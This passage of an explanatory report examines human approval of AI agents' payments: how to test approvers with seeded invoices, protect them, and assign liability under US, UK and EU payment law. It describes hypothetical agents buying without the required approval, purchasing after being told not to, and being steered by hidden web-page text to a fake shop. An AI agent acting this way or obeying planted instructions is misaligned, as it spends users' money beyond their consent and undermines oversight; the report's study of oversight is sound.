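For payments, the review clock should start when the approver opens the request and pause when the screen is idle. A five-second decision may be fine for a familiar $60 bill. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether review time rises with the complexity of the agent's work, which is more informative than the average review time. They also propose tracking whether approvers ask for more evidence when the stakes rise. But an approver can open a document without reading it, and a saved screen shows only that the information was available.

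IMDA treats a low rate of rejections and changes as a possible sign of rubber-stamping, although careful approvers also have low rates when errors are rare. Yu and colleagues would flag long runs of approvals for a second look, but careful approvers can produce these too. If 0.5% of payments are bad, an approver who makes no mistakes has about a 37% chance of approving a given 200 payments in a row.

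Targets make the rejection rate even less useful. Suppose a manager expects each approver to reject at least 2% of payments. An approver who reviews forty payments a day would have to reject four a week, although only about one bad payment arrives each week. Even an approver who catches every error would have to reject three good payments to meet the target. A target for edits would make the edit rate less useful too, since an approver can meet it by correcting punctuation.

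IMDA also suggests using data analysis to find approvers whose decisions differ greatly from the norm. This could identify someone who has stopped reading the requests, or someone who handles the most unusual suppliers. It would not help if the whole team approves by reflex, because nobody would stand out.

### A seeded test for the invoice approver

Suppose the firm wants to know how often its employee notices a deposit that a supplier forgot to deduct. A tester from outside the accounts team prepares a $2,600 invoice for packing tape from a regular supplier. The invoice matches the order and the delivery note, but the payment history shows a $650 deposit, so the correct payment is $1,950. The employee receives the test request among the day's forty real ones.

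The tester decides in advance which responses count as catching the error. These include rejecting the payment because of the deposit, changing the amount to $1,950, and asking about the deposit. The tester needs the approver's reason as well as the decision, because rejecting the payment over an odd-looking date would not count.

An approver who catches each error with probability *c* has a *c*ⁿ chance of catching *n* independent errors in a row. If *c* is 0.9 and *n* is 29, that chance is about 4.7%. If an approver catches all 29, the firm can therefore be 95% confident that the approver's catch rate is above 90%. After a single miss, the firm needs more tests to support the same conclusion.

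| Catch rate to support with 95% confidence | Tests needed with no misses | Tests needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Above 80% | 14 | 22 |
| Above 90% | 29 | 46 |
| Above 95% | 59 | 93 |

An approver who catches 95% of errors has only a 23% chance of catching 29 in a row, so a firm that requires a perfect score on 29 test errors will usually fail a good approver. The firm should fix the number of tests and permitted misses beforehand. If it keeps testing until the score looks good, the stated confidence will be too high.

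Suppose the employee catches 36 of 40 bad payments in a test, or 90%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 77% to 96%, using the Wilson method, which suits small samples. If the employee reviews 50 bad payments a year, they might miss anywhere from 2 to 12 of them.

A combined score can also hide a weak approver. If four employees take ten tests each and catch 36 errors in total, three may have caught all ten and the fourth only six. Ten tests are too few to be sure about the fourth employee, since the interval for that employee's catch rate runs from 31% to 83%, but the result is reason enough to test that employee further. A combined score can also hide a type of error that the team often misses. For example, a team might catch every duplicate invoice but miss a fifth of the forgotten deposits.

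At one test per working day, 29 tests take about six weeks, which is longer than the one-month life of Hsu and colleagues' example Profiles. If the approval step caught all 20 tests run in a month, that would support a catch rate above 86%. The firm could run two tests a day, or combine several months if neither the agent nor the approval step has changed.

### Making the tests realistic and harmless

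Airports have long used seeded tests, in which software inserts pre-recorded X-ray images of weapons into the images of passengers' bags and records whether the security officer notices. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 officers at a European airport rate these images. About 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% when the software placed the weapon among loose items in a tray and 8% when it placed the weapon in a bag.

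Officers may learn to spot the flaws instead of the weapons. An approver could likewise learn that test invoices always arrive at nine o'clock or come from unfamiliar suppliers. The catch rate for test invoices would then rise while real errors continued to get through.

A forensic laboratory in Houston has shown that realistic tests are possible. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a separate quality team copied the packaging, paperwork and wording of real submissions. The team submitted 973 disguised samples between 2015 and 2018, and analysts recognised only 51 as tests. The paper also cites a 1977 study in which laboratories made more errors on disguised samples than on tests they knew about, which is a reason not to rely on announced tests.

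For payments, the best errors to copy are those behind the firm's own past losses and near misses. The error must also be one that the payment software lets through to the approver. If the software already rejects unverified accounts, a request with a false account number tests only the software. The request must contain enough information to reveal the error, so someone who knows the work should first check that they can find it from what the screen shows. Afterwards, the firm can ask approvers which requests they suspected were tests, and stop using any that several people recognised.

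The payment service should keep a hidden list of test transactions and refuse to execute them, even with a valid approval, so that a test can't move money. The tester should first approve one of these transactions to check that the block works. A simpler safeguard is to change only the text on the screen, as Anthropic did in its experiment with dangerous commands.

A test can do harm even if no money moves. The invented $650 deposit must not enter the supplier's real account, count towards a spending cap or appear in the firm's books. The Houston laboratory kept the DNA profiles of its test samples out of the national database for a similar reason. A careful approver may also respond to a test by calling the supplier or blocking its account, so someone on the testing team has to be available to intervene.

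Adding one bad test request to every forty real payments raises the share of bad requests that approvers see from 0.5% to about 3%. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that people detect fewer threats when threats are rare, and that airports insert test weapons into screening partly to counter this. The measured catch rate therefore applies to approvers who regularly see tests, and the firm should not assume that it will last if testing stops.

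### After a failed test

One missed error is weak evidence of how reliable an approver is, because someone who catches 90% of errors has about a 65% chance of missing at least one in ten tests. The firm should look for a pattern in the log before it chooses a remedy.

If approvers miss errors late in long sessions, they need breaks or shorter shifts. If they miss errors after months on the same suppliers, rotation may help. An approver who opened the right documents but misunderstood them needs training, and IMDA recommends teaching people the common ways agents fail, such as relying on an outdated policy. When several approvers miss the same error, the approval request is the more likely cause.

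Sometimes the approver has too many requests. The ICO tells organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload. A firm can raise the approval threshold, add staff or choose a different agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

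Under European rules, airport security officers who fall below a minimum score on the inserted images must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening. A firm could do the same for people who approve large payments. It should also recheck recent large payments approved by anyone who fails, while there may still be time to recover the money. A better score on the next tests does not prove that the training worked, because some people who scored badly by chance will improve without any help.

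### Protecting the approvers

An approval log is also a detailed record of an employee's working day. Mitchell and colleagues describe this kind of monitoring as workplace surveillance and warn that firms could reuse the data to evaluate performance. Hsu and colleagues call for labour protections and safeguards against punitive use, but do not specify them.

If a firm disciplined anyone who missed even one of ten tests, it would punish about two thirds of the approvers who catch 90% of errors and give the rest another reason to reject anything doubtful. A firm should therefore never punish someone for a single miss. It should also tell approvers that tests take place, what the log records and who can read it, and let them challenge a test they consider unfair.

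Deciding who should see individual scores is harder. If managers see only the team's average, they can't easily use the results against anyone, but they also can't help an approver who is struggling. As a compromise, the testing team could keep the individual results and arrange breaks or training, while managers receive only totals. If someone keeps failing after retraining, the firm still has to move that person to other work, preferably without cutting their pay.

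Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing output targets that discourage scrutiny and choosing overseers who do not benefit from the approval. A sales manager with a monthly bonus at stake is a poor choice to approve refunds, even if they score well on the tests.

### Losing the skill to judge

Breaks and rotation help with fatigue, but Mitchell and colleagues also worry that employees may gradually lose their skill at checking. An employee who matched invoices by hand learned which suppliers forget deposits and what a normal carton order looks like. Once the agent does the matching, the employee gets less practice at finding evidence and questioning it. A new employee may never acquire the skill.

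Mitchell and colleagues also describe how this decline could affect the agent if developers train or evaluate it using people's approvals. If tired or inexperienced approvers accept confident summaries that are easy to skim, training on those approvals could produce more such summaries, which would make errors harder to notice. The paper presents this as a possible feedback loop and does not measure it in any deployed agent.

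One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person must authorise as part of a multi-step plan. This difference may make adaptation harder, but it does not show how much skill a payment approver will lose. For example, matching an invoice to an order may be easier to relearn than programming.

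A firm can measure and slow approvers' loss of skill by having them regularly do the underlying work without the agent. If an employee prepares two of the day's forty invoices by hand, at ten minutes each, the practice costs $10 a day at $30 an hour. Comparing the results with a known answer would show whether accuracy is falling. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that people record their own view before they see the AI's recommendation. The employee could work out what the firm owes Marlow from the order and the payment history before opening the agent's proposal.

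This practice also keeps people able to pay suppliers and staff when the agent is unavailable. IMDA warns that losing such skills can affect business continuity. Losing them can also weaken the audit, because seeded tests depend on people who know which errors are plausible and which would be expensive. A firm that no longer has anyone who can prepare a payment by hand will struggle to write a good test.

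## Who answers for an approved transaction that goes wrong

Even a well-tested approval step lets some bad transactions through. To decide who bears the loss, payment law usually starts with whether the payer authorised the payment. The bank normally has to refund an unauthorised payment, but a payer who authorised it normally has to recover the money from whoever received it. Clicking "Approve" is strong evidence of authorisation, so it can move the loss from the bank to the person who clicked.

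A user's approval click matters more for liability in the UK and EU, where the law depends heavily on the payer's consent, than in the United States. In the US, someone who gives an agent access to a card or account may be liable for what it buys even without approving the purchase.

### Four versions of one purchase

Suppose a shopper tells an agent to find size 9 running shoes for under $200 and to ask before buying. The agent finds a pair for $180. The purchase could go wrong in four ways.

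1. No approval. The agent buys the shoes without asking.
2. Wrong item. The agent selects size 6, the approval request shows the size, and the shopper approves it.
3. Deceived agent. Hidden text on a web page sends the agent to a fake shop. The request looks normal and the shopper approves it, but no shoes arrive.
4. No delivery. The shopper approves the right shoes from a genuine shop, which never sends them.

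The table applies current payment rules to each case. Several entries are predictions, because the rules predate agents that shop.

| Case | US credit card | US debit card | UK bank transfer | EU bank transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | Shopper probably pays if they gave the agent the card | Shopper probably pays if they gave the agent access | Bank refunds if the shopper's consent did not cover the purchase | Same as the UK |
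| Wrong item | Shopper pays, unless the shop accepts a return | Same | Same | Same |
| Deceived agent | Shopper can dispute the missing shoes with the card issuer | Shopper probably pays | Bank may have to reimburse the shopper as a scam victim | Shopper probably pays |
| No delivery | Shopper can dispute the charge with the card issuer | Shopper has to pursue the shop | Shopper has to pursue the shop | Shopper has to pursue the shop |

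Card networks also have their own dispute rules, which may help a debit-card shopper where the law does not.

### Access and authority in the United States

Under a US federal rule, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, a cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use. If a stranger orders something online with only the card's details, the cardholder owes nothing.

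But use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder received no benefit. A cardholder who lends a card to a relative or colleague is liable for everything that person buys, even beyond what the cardholder allowed, until the cardholder tells the issuer that the permission has ended. If the same rule covers agents, a shopper who stored a card with the agent would owe the full $180 in the first case, even though the shopper had told the agent to ask first.

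A separate rule, Regulation E, covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. Under its definition, reproduced in BankersOnline's *Part 1005*, whether a transfer is unauthorised depends on whether the person who made it had actual authority. But the definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave the means of access, so it protects shoppers less than that test suggests. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, the consumer is "fully liable" if that person exceeds the authority given.

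Both rules refer to a "person", and nobody has settled whether that includes an agent or the company behind it. If it does not, a bank could argue that the agent is the shopper's tool, so the shopper made the purchase. The shopper could reply that nobody with authority made it. After a symposium on the subject, the Consumer Bankers Association, a US trade group, concluded in a white paper that existing consumer protection rules have "an uncertain application" to agents' payments. Chargeflow (2026), which sells software for handling disputed charges, found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents as of November.

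The design of the payment product could affect the answer. ChatGPT Wallet gives the agent no payment token until the user approves, so a purchase that went through without approval would look more like a stranger using stolen card details than a relative overspending on a borrowed card.

Once the shopper has approved, the method of payment matters more than the agent. A credit-card holder who cannot settle a dispute with a shop can raise it with the card issuer and withhold payment. This helps in the third case as well as the fourth, because a fake shop that sends nothing has also failed to deliver. To qualify, the purchase must exceed $50 and have taken place in the shopper's home state or within 100 miles of their address. State law decides where an online purchase takes place.

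The shopper can withhold only what they still owe on the purchase when they first complain. A shopper who has already paid the bill may have nothing left to withhold, but can still report the missing shoes as a billing error if they do so in time.

Regulation E gives debit-card users no equivalent right, but it does treat a transfer as unauthorised if a thief obtained the card or code from the consumer by fraud. If the fake shop kept the card number and charged it again a week later, the second charge would probably count as unauthorised. The first charge of $180 probably would not, because the shopper approved it.

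### Consent and deception in the United Kingdom

RUSI's Arzu Abbasova describes two ways to recover money from a UK bank. If the payer did not consent to a payment, it is unauthorised and the bank must refund it promptly. Since October 2024, banks have also had to reimburse some scam victims who did authorise the payment. A payer can consent in advance, so an agent's payment can be authorised even if nobody approved it at the time.

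In the first case, the shopper has a good argument for a refund, because they consented only to purchases that the agent had checked with them. But this is difficult to prove to a bank that received a valid payment instruction. Malcolm Dowden, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, thinks the core issue in agentic payments is determining when an agent's payment exceeds the authority the payer gave.

The same problem arises in RUSI's example, described earlier, where a small business's agent pays an altered invoice without approval. The bank can argue that the business authorised the payment by giving the agent the power to pay. Abbasova points out that permission to pay existing suppliers at verified accounts is different from permission to choose who gets paid, and the rules do not settle which of these a customer grants when setting up an agent.

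The scam rules may not help the business either. They cover payments made because a fraudster deceived "a consumer", but here the fraudster deceived only software. Abbasova therefore sees a gap between the two kinds of protection.

An approval step could help close that gap. In the third case, the shopper believed a false request and approved the payment. They can no longer argue that the payment was unauthorised, but they can argue that the fraudster deceived them through the agent. That would be harder to show for a shopper whose agent paid the fake shop without asking for approval. The scam rules do not settle whether deception through an agent counts, so the argument may still fail.

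The scam rules do not cover the second case, where there was no fraudster, or the fourth, where a genuine shop broke its promise. A shopper who used a credit card may have a claim against the card issuer under separate consumer-credit law.

In the UK, HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) asks whether the rules on consent, authentication and liability for unauthorised payments need updating for agents. The consultation closed on 6 October, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Modernising Payment Services Regulation HM Treasury Consultation* (2026). The Treasury also plans to move the authentication rules from legislation to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which could then revise them more easily. Payment Expert (2026) reports that this year the FCA named agentic payments as a live question in its payment priorities for the first time, but did not change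 any rules.

### The European Union's current and future rules

The EU's current payment directive has a similar test of consent, and a recent ruling strengthens the payer's position when consent is missing. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Payment services* (2026) describes a case in which a Polish bank's customer entered her login details on a fake copy of its website, and a thief transferred about €700. The bank refused a refund because it thought she had been grossly negligent.

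The court ruled that a bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, even if it believes the customer was grossly negligent. The only exception is a reasonable suspicion that the customer committed fraud, which the bank must report to the authorities. After refunding the payment, the bank can try to recover the money from the customer, but it has to prove gross negligence.

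This would help a shopper whose agent bought shoes without approval, since the bank could not withhold the refund just because the shopper had been careless with the agent's access. But the ruling does not decide when an agent's payment is unauthorised, so a bank could still dispute that this one was. In the other three cases the shopper approved the payment, so the right to an immediate refund probably does not apply.

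A new EU payment regulation would change some of these results. The Council, which represents member governments, adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A parliamentary committee approved the text on 1 December, and the final vote is due on 14 December (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026). If it passes, the new rules will start to apply 18 to 21 months after publication (Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, *Ue*), which would be mid-2028 at the earliest.

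Under the agreed text of the EU payments regulation, a payment that a fraudster initiates or changes counts as unauthorised, and the payment provider is liable, according to Linklaters' *PSD3 breakthrough EU legislators agree payments regulation reforms*. It is unclear whether hidden instructions that lead an agent to a fake shop "change" a payment. The shopper could argue that the fraudster chose the payee. The bank could reply that the shopper saw and approved the payee. If the bank's argument succeeded, the shopper would be worse off for having approved the payment than if the agent had paid without asking.

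The regulation would also require refunds, under certain conditions, for people tricked by someone posing as their bank. That requirement would not cover payments to a fake shoe shop.

### When the payer is a firm

Firms have less protection than consumers. Suppose an altered invoice leads an accounts employee to approve a $4,800 payment to a criminal's account. In the US, Regulation E covers only consumers' accounts, so who bears the loss depends mainly on state commercial law and the firm's contract with its bank. In the UK, the scam rules cover charities and the smallest businesses, but not larger firms.

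Prevention is therefore worth more to a firm than a legal claim. The new EU regulation would require payment providers to check that the payee's name matches the account number on every credit transfer. This check could expose the altered account before the money leaves, if the warning reaches someone who understands it.

The $50 limit also applies to corporate credit cards, but an issuer that provides a firm with ten or more employee cards can agree different terms with it. The right to withhold payment over undelivered goods applies only to consumer purchases. The federal rules limit what an employee could owe if someone else misuses the card, but not if the employee uses it in an unauthorised way. Approving an agent's bad purchase might count as such misuse by the employee, depending on what the employer allowed.

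### Mandates as evidence in disputes

In a disagreement about consent, each side needs evidence of what the user authorised. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), by the researcher Aashis Luitel, gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The shop has an order from the user's account, the payment service has a charge, and the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy. All three records may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction.

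The agent may have used a permission that the user granted weeks earlier. The instruction for this particular task never leaves the provider's system, so the shop's software accepts the order after checking only that the permission is valid. If the user blames the provider, the provider holds the best evidence and also has the most to lose from it.

A mandate, the signed record used in AP2, can carry that instruction to the shop and the payment company. Its value as evidence differs across the four cases.

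| Case | What a mandate could help to prove | What the parties would still need |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | That no valid approval for this purchase exists | Evidence of what access the shopper had given the agent |
| Wrong item | That the shopper approved size 6 | The original request for size 9 |
| Deceived agent | Which shop and price the shopper approved | A record of what the agent read |
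| No delivery | What the shop promised to send | Delivery records |

In the second case, the mandate is evidence against the shopper in a dispute with the shop. Together with the original request, it may help the shopper in a dispute with the agent's provider, so users should keep a record of their instructions as well as their receipts.

Courts and banks do not have to treat a mandate as conclusive. Under the current EU directive and the UK regulations, a bank's record that someone used a card or login is not necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised the payment. A US card issuer that wants to hold a cardholder liable must carry out a reasonable investigation. It might compare the charge with past purchases, check where the goods went, or ask about the authority of the person who used the card. The issuer could readily consider a mandate as well, but the rules do not specify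 how much weight to give it.

The AI AGENT Act, a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would generally require certain agents that act for users to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct the US standards agency to identify or develop technical standards for verifying what a user delegated. Luitel notes that the bill would not expressly require evidence that links the systems of the agent's provider, the shop and the payment company, which is what the shirt buyer lacks.

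### What authorities ask of firms

Financial regulators have started to recommend approval steps, but mostly don't require them. In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board published a consultation report, open for comment until 22 July, with 12 proposed practices for financial firms that use AI. According to Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*, the practices are not binding. They include limits on what agents can do and human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above certain thresholds.

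The proposals also include adapting firms' personnel controls and treating agents as "synthetic employees". The comparison is useful for deciding an agent's permissions and supervision, since a firm would not give a new clerk unlimited access to its bank account. But it does not settle who pays for mistakes. Employers are often liable for harm their employees cause at work, but software can't sign an employment contract or be held to one.

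IMDA's framework for agentic AI, published in January 2026, is also voluntary, but its advice on approvals is more detailed. In the US, the banking agencies' April 2026 guidance on model risk management excludes agentic AI, so banks cannot use it as a standard for an approval step.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is binding, but only for systems the law classes as high-risk, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. Developers must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much, and override or stop it. Chargeflow notes that shopping agents are not on the Act's main list of high-risk uses. An agent that only pays invoices does not appear to be on it either.

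| Rule or document | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| US rules on credit cards and electronic transfers | Binding |
| UK rules on consent and scam reimbursement | Binding; the government is reviewing the payment regulations |
| Current EU payment directive | Binding through national laws |
| New EU payment regulation | Not yet law |
| FSB practices | Non-binding proposals |
| IMDA framework | Voluntary |
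| US guidance on model risk | Advice, with agentic AI out of scope |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Applies to high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type |

A firm can follow the advice and still face payment claims. For example, a bank that requires human approval above a sensible threshold could still owe a customer a refund for an unauthorised payment.

### Who should bear the loss

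The simplest position is that the user should pay, because they chose the agent, decided what it could access and approved the purchase. Some banks already take this approach to agents from other companies. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) warns customers that the US bank may treat requests from a third-party AI tool as if they came directly from the customer. The terms took effect on 24 November. A contract cannot waive the rights that US law gives consumers over electronic transfers, but it can affect the outcome where those rights are unclear.

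Supporters of this position can also argue that agents don't need special rules. Center for Data Innovation's *Agentic commerce is coming* (2026) quotes Jodie Kelley, head of a US payments trade group, who told Congress that many existing principles, including authorisation, consent and liability, still apply. This is also the best reply to Abbasova. If courts can decide what a human assistant had permission to buy, they can do the same for software. A rule that made banks refund every customer whose agent was deceived would make them cover losses caused by software they neither built nor chose. Abbasova's point about the scam rules is harder to answer this way, because the problem there is the wording of an existing rule.

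The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone" is a reason to doubt that the approver should always be held responsible. The term describes a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. An employee who approves a payment from a misleading summary fits this description well. The experiments described earlier strengthen the argument because they found that most people miss bad requests. A company that knows this can still point to the employee's approval when a transaction goes wrong.

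One objection to Elish is that approvers sometimes do have control. The shopper who approved size 6 could read the size and was the only person who knew it was wrong. If approval never had consequences, people would have less reason to read the request. Elish's idea also explains how blame can fall on the wrong person, but not which company should pay instead.

The company that provides the agent could be held responsible. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports a New York enforcement attorney's argument that the provider should answer for software that exceeds its instructions. The provider controls the model, often designs the approval screen and can spread the cost of mistakes over many users. Having to pay for mistakes would also give it a direct reason to reduce them.

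The drawback is that the provider may not know what the user wanted. Someone who regrets a purchase could claim that the agent misunderstood, and the provider would struggle to disprove this if the instructions on file were vague. The provider might then ask for approval of every detail, so users would get more requests and give each one less attention. The position works best for clear breaches, such as when an agent buys a shirt after the user told it not to.

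Wagman suggests settling in advance who bears each kind of loss, for example by asking who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. The payment card industry set a precedent when it introduced chip cards. Whichever party had not adopted the technology bore certain losses from counterfeit cards, which gave shops and banks a strong reason to upgrade. Clear rules about who bears losses would also let insurers price the risk.

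To apply the test to invented figures, suppose that agents make a million purchases a year and 1,000 of them go to fake shops, at $180 each. The total loss is $180,000. If users spent two minutes checking the shop for each purchase, and their time was worth $15 an hour, the checks would cost $500,000, more than the fraud. If the agent's provider could compare each shop with a list of known fakes for one cent, the checks would cost $10,000 and, even if they caught only 60% of the fakes, would prevent $108,000 of loss. The provider should therefore bear the loss from fake shops.

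The same test gives a different answer for the size 6 shoes, because the shopper can read the size in a second or two. But a quick click doesn't make the user the cheapest preventer of every error. The test should compare the cost of each loss prevented, which can be high even for a quick click if it catches almost nothing.

The main objection to Wagman's approach is that nobody knows these costs reliably, and they change as agents and fraud change. Several companies may also each be able to prevent part of a loss. A court that worked out who could have prevented the loss most cheaply for each $180 purchase would spend far more than $180 every time. Fixed categories would be cheaper to apply but would assign some losses to the wrong party.

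Even if the categories were clear, someone would have to choose them. AI, payment and commerce companies are now writing the technical standards for agents' purchases. Wagman expects them to do well on identity and payment data, where they all benefit from compatible systems, but badly on liability, because each would prefer the loss to fall on another.

Wagman also proposes a duty of loyalty, meaning enforceable standards for whose interests an agent serves and how it discloses paid influence. Brokers and financial advisers already have comparable duties. OpenAI takes no share of ChatGPT Wallet purchases at launch, but a provider that later earned commission from shops would have a conflict of interest that users could not see. A breach would be hard to prove when an agent rejects hundreds of products for every one it proposes, unless the provider had to record those choices and let an independent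 investigator examine them.
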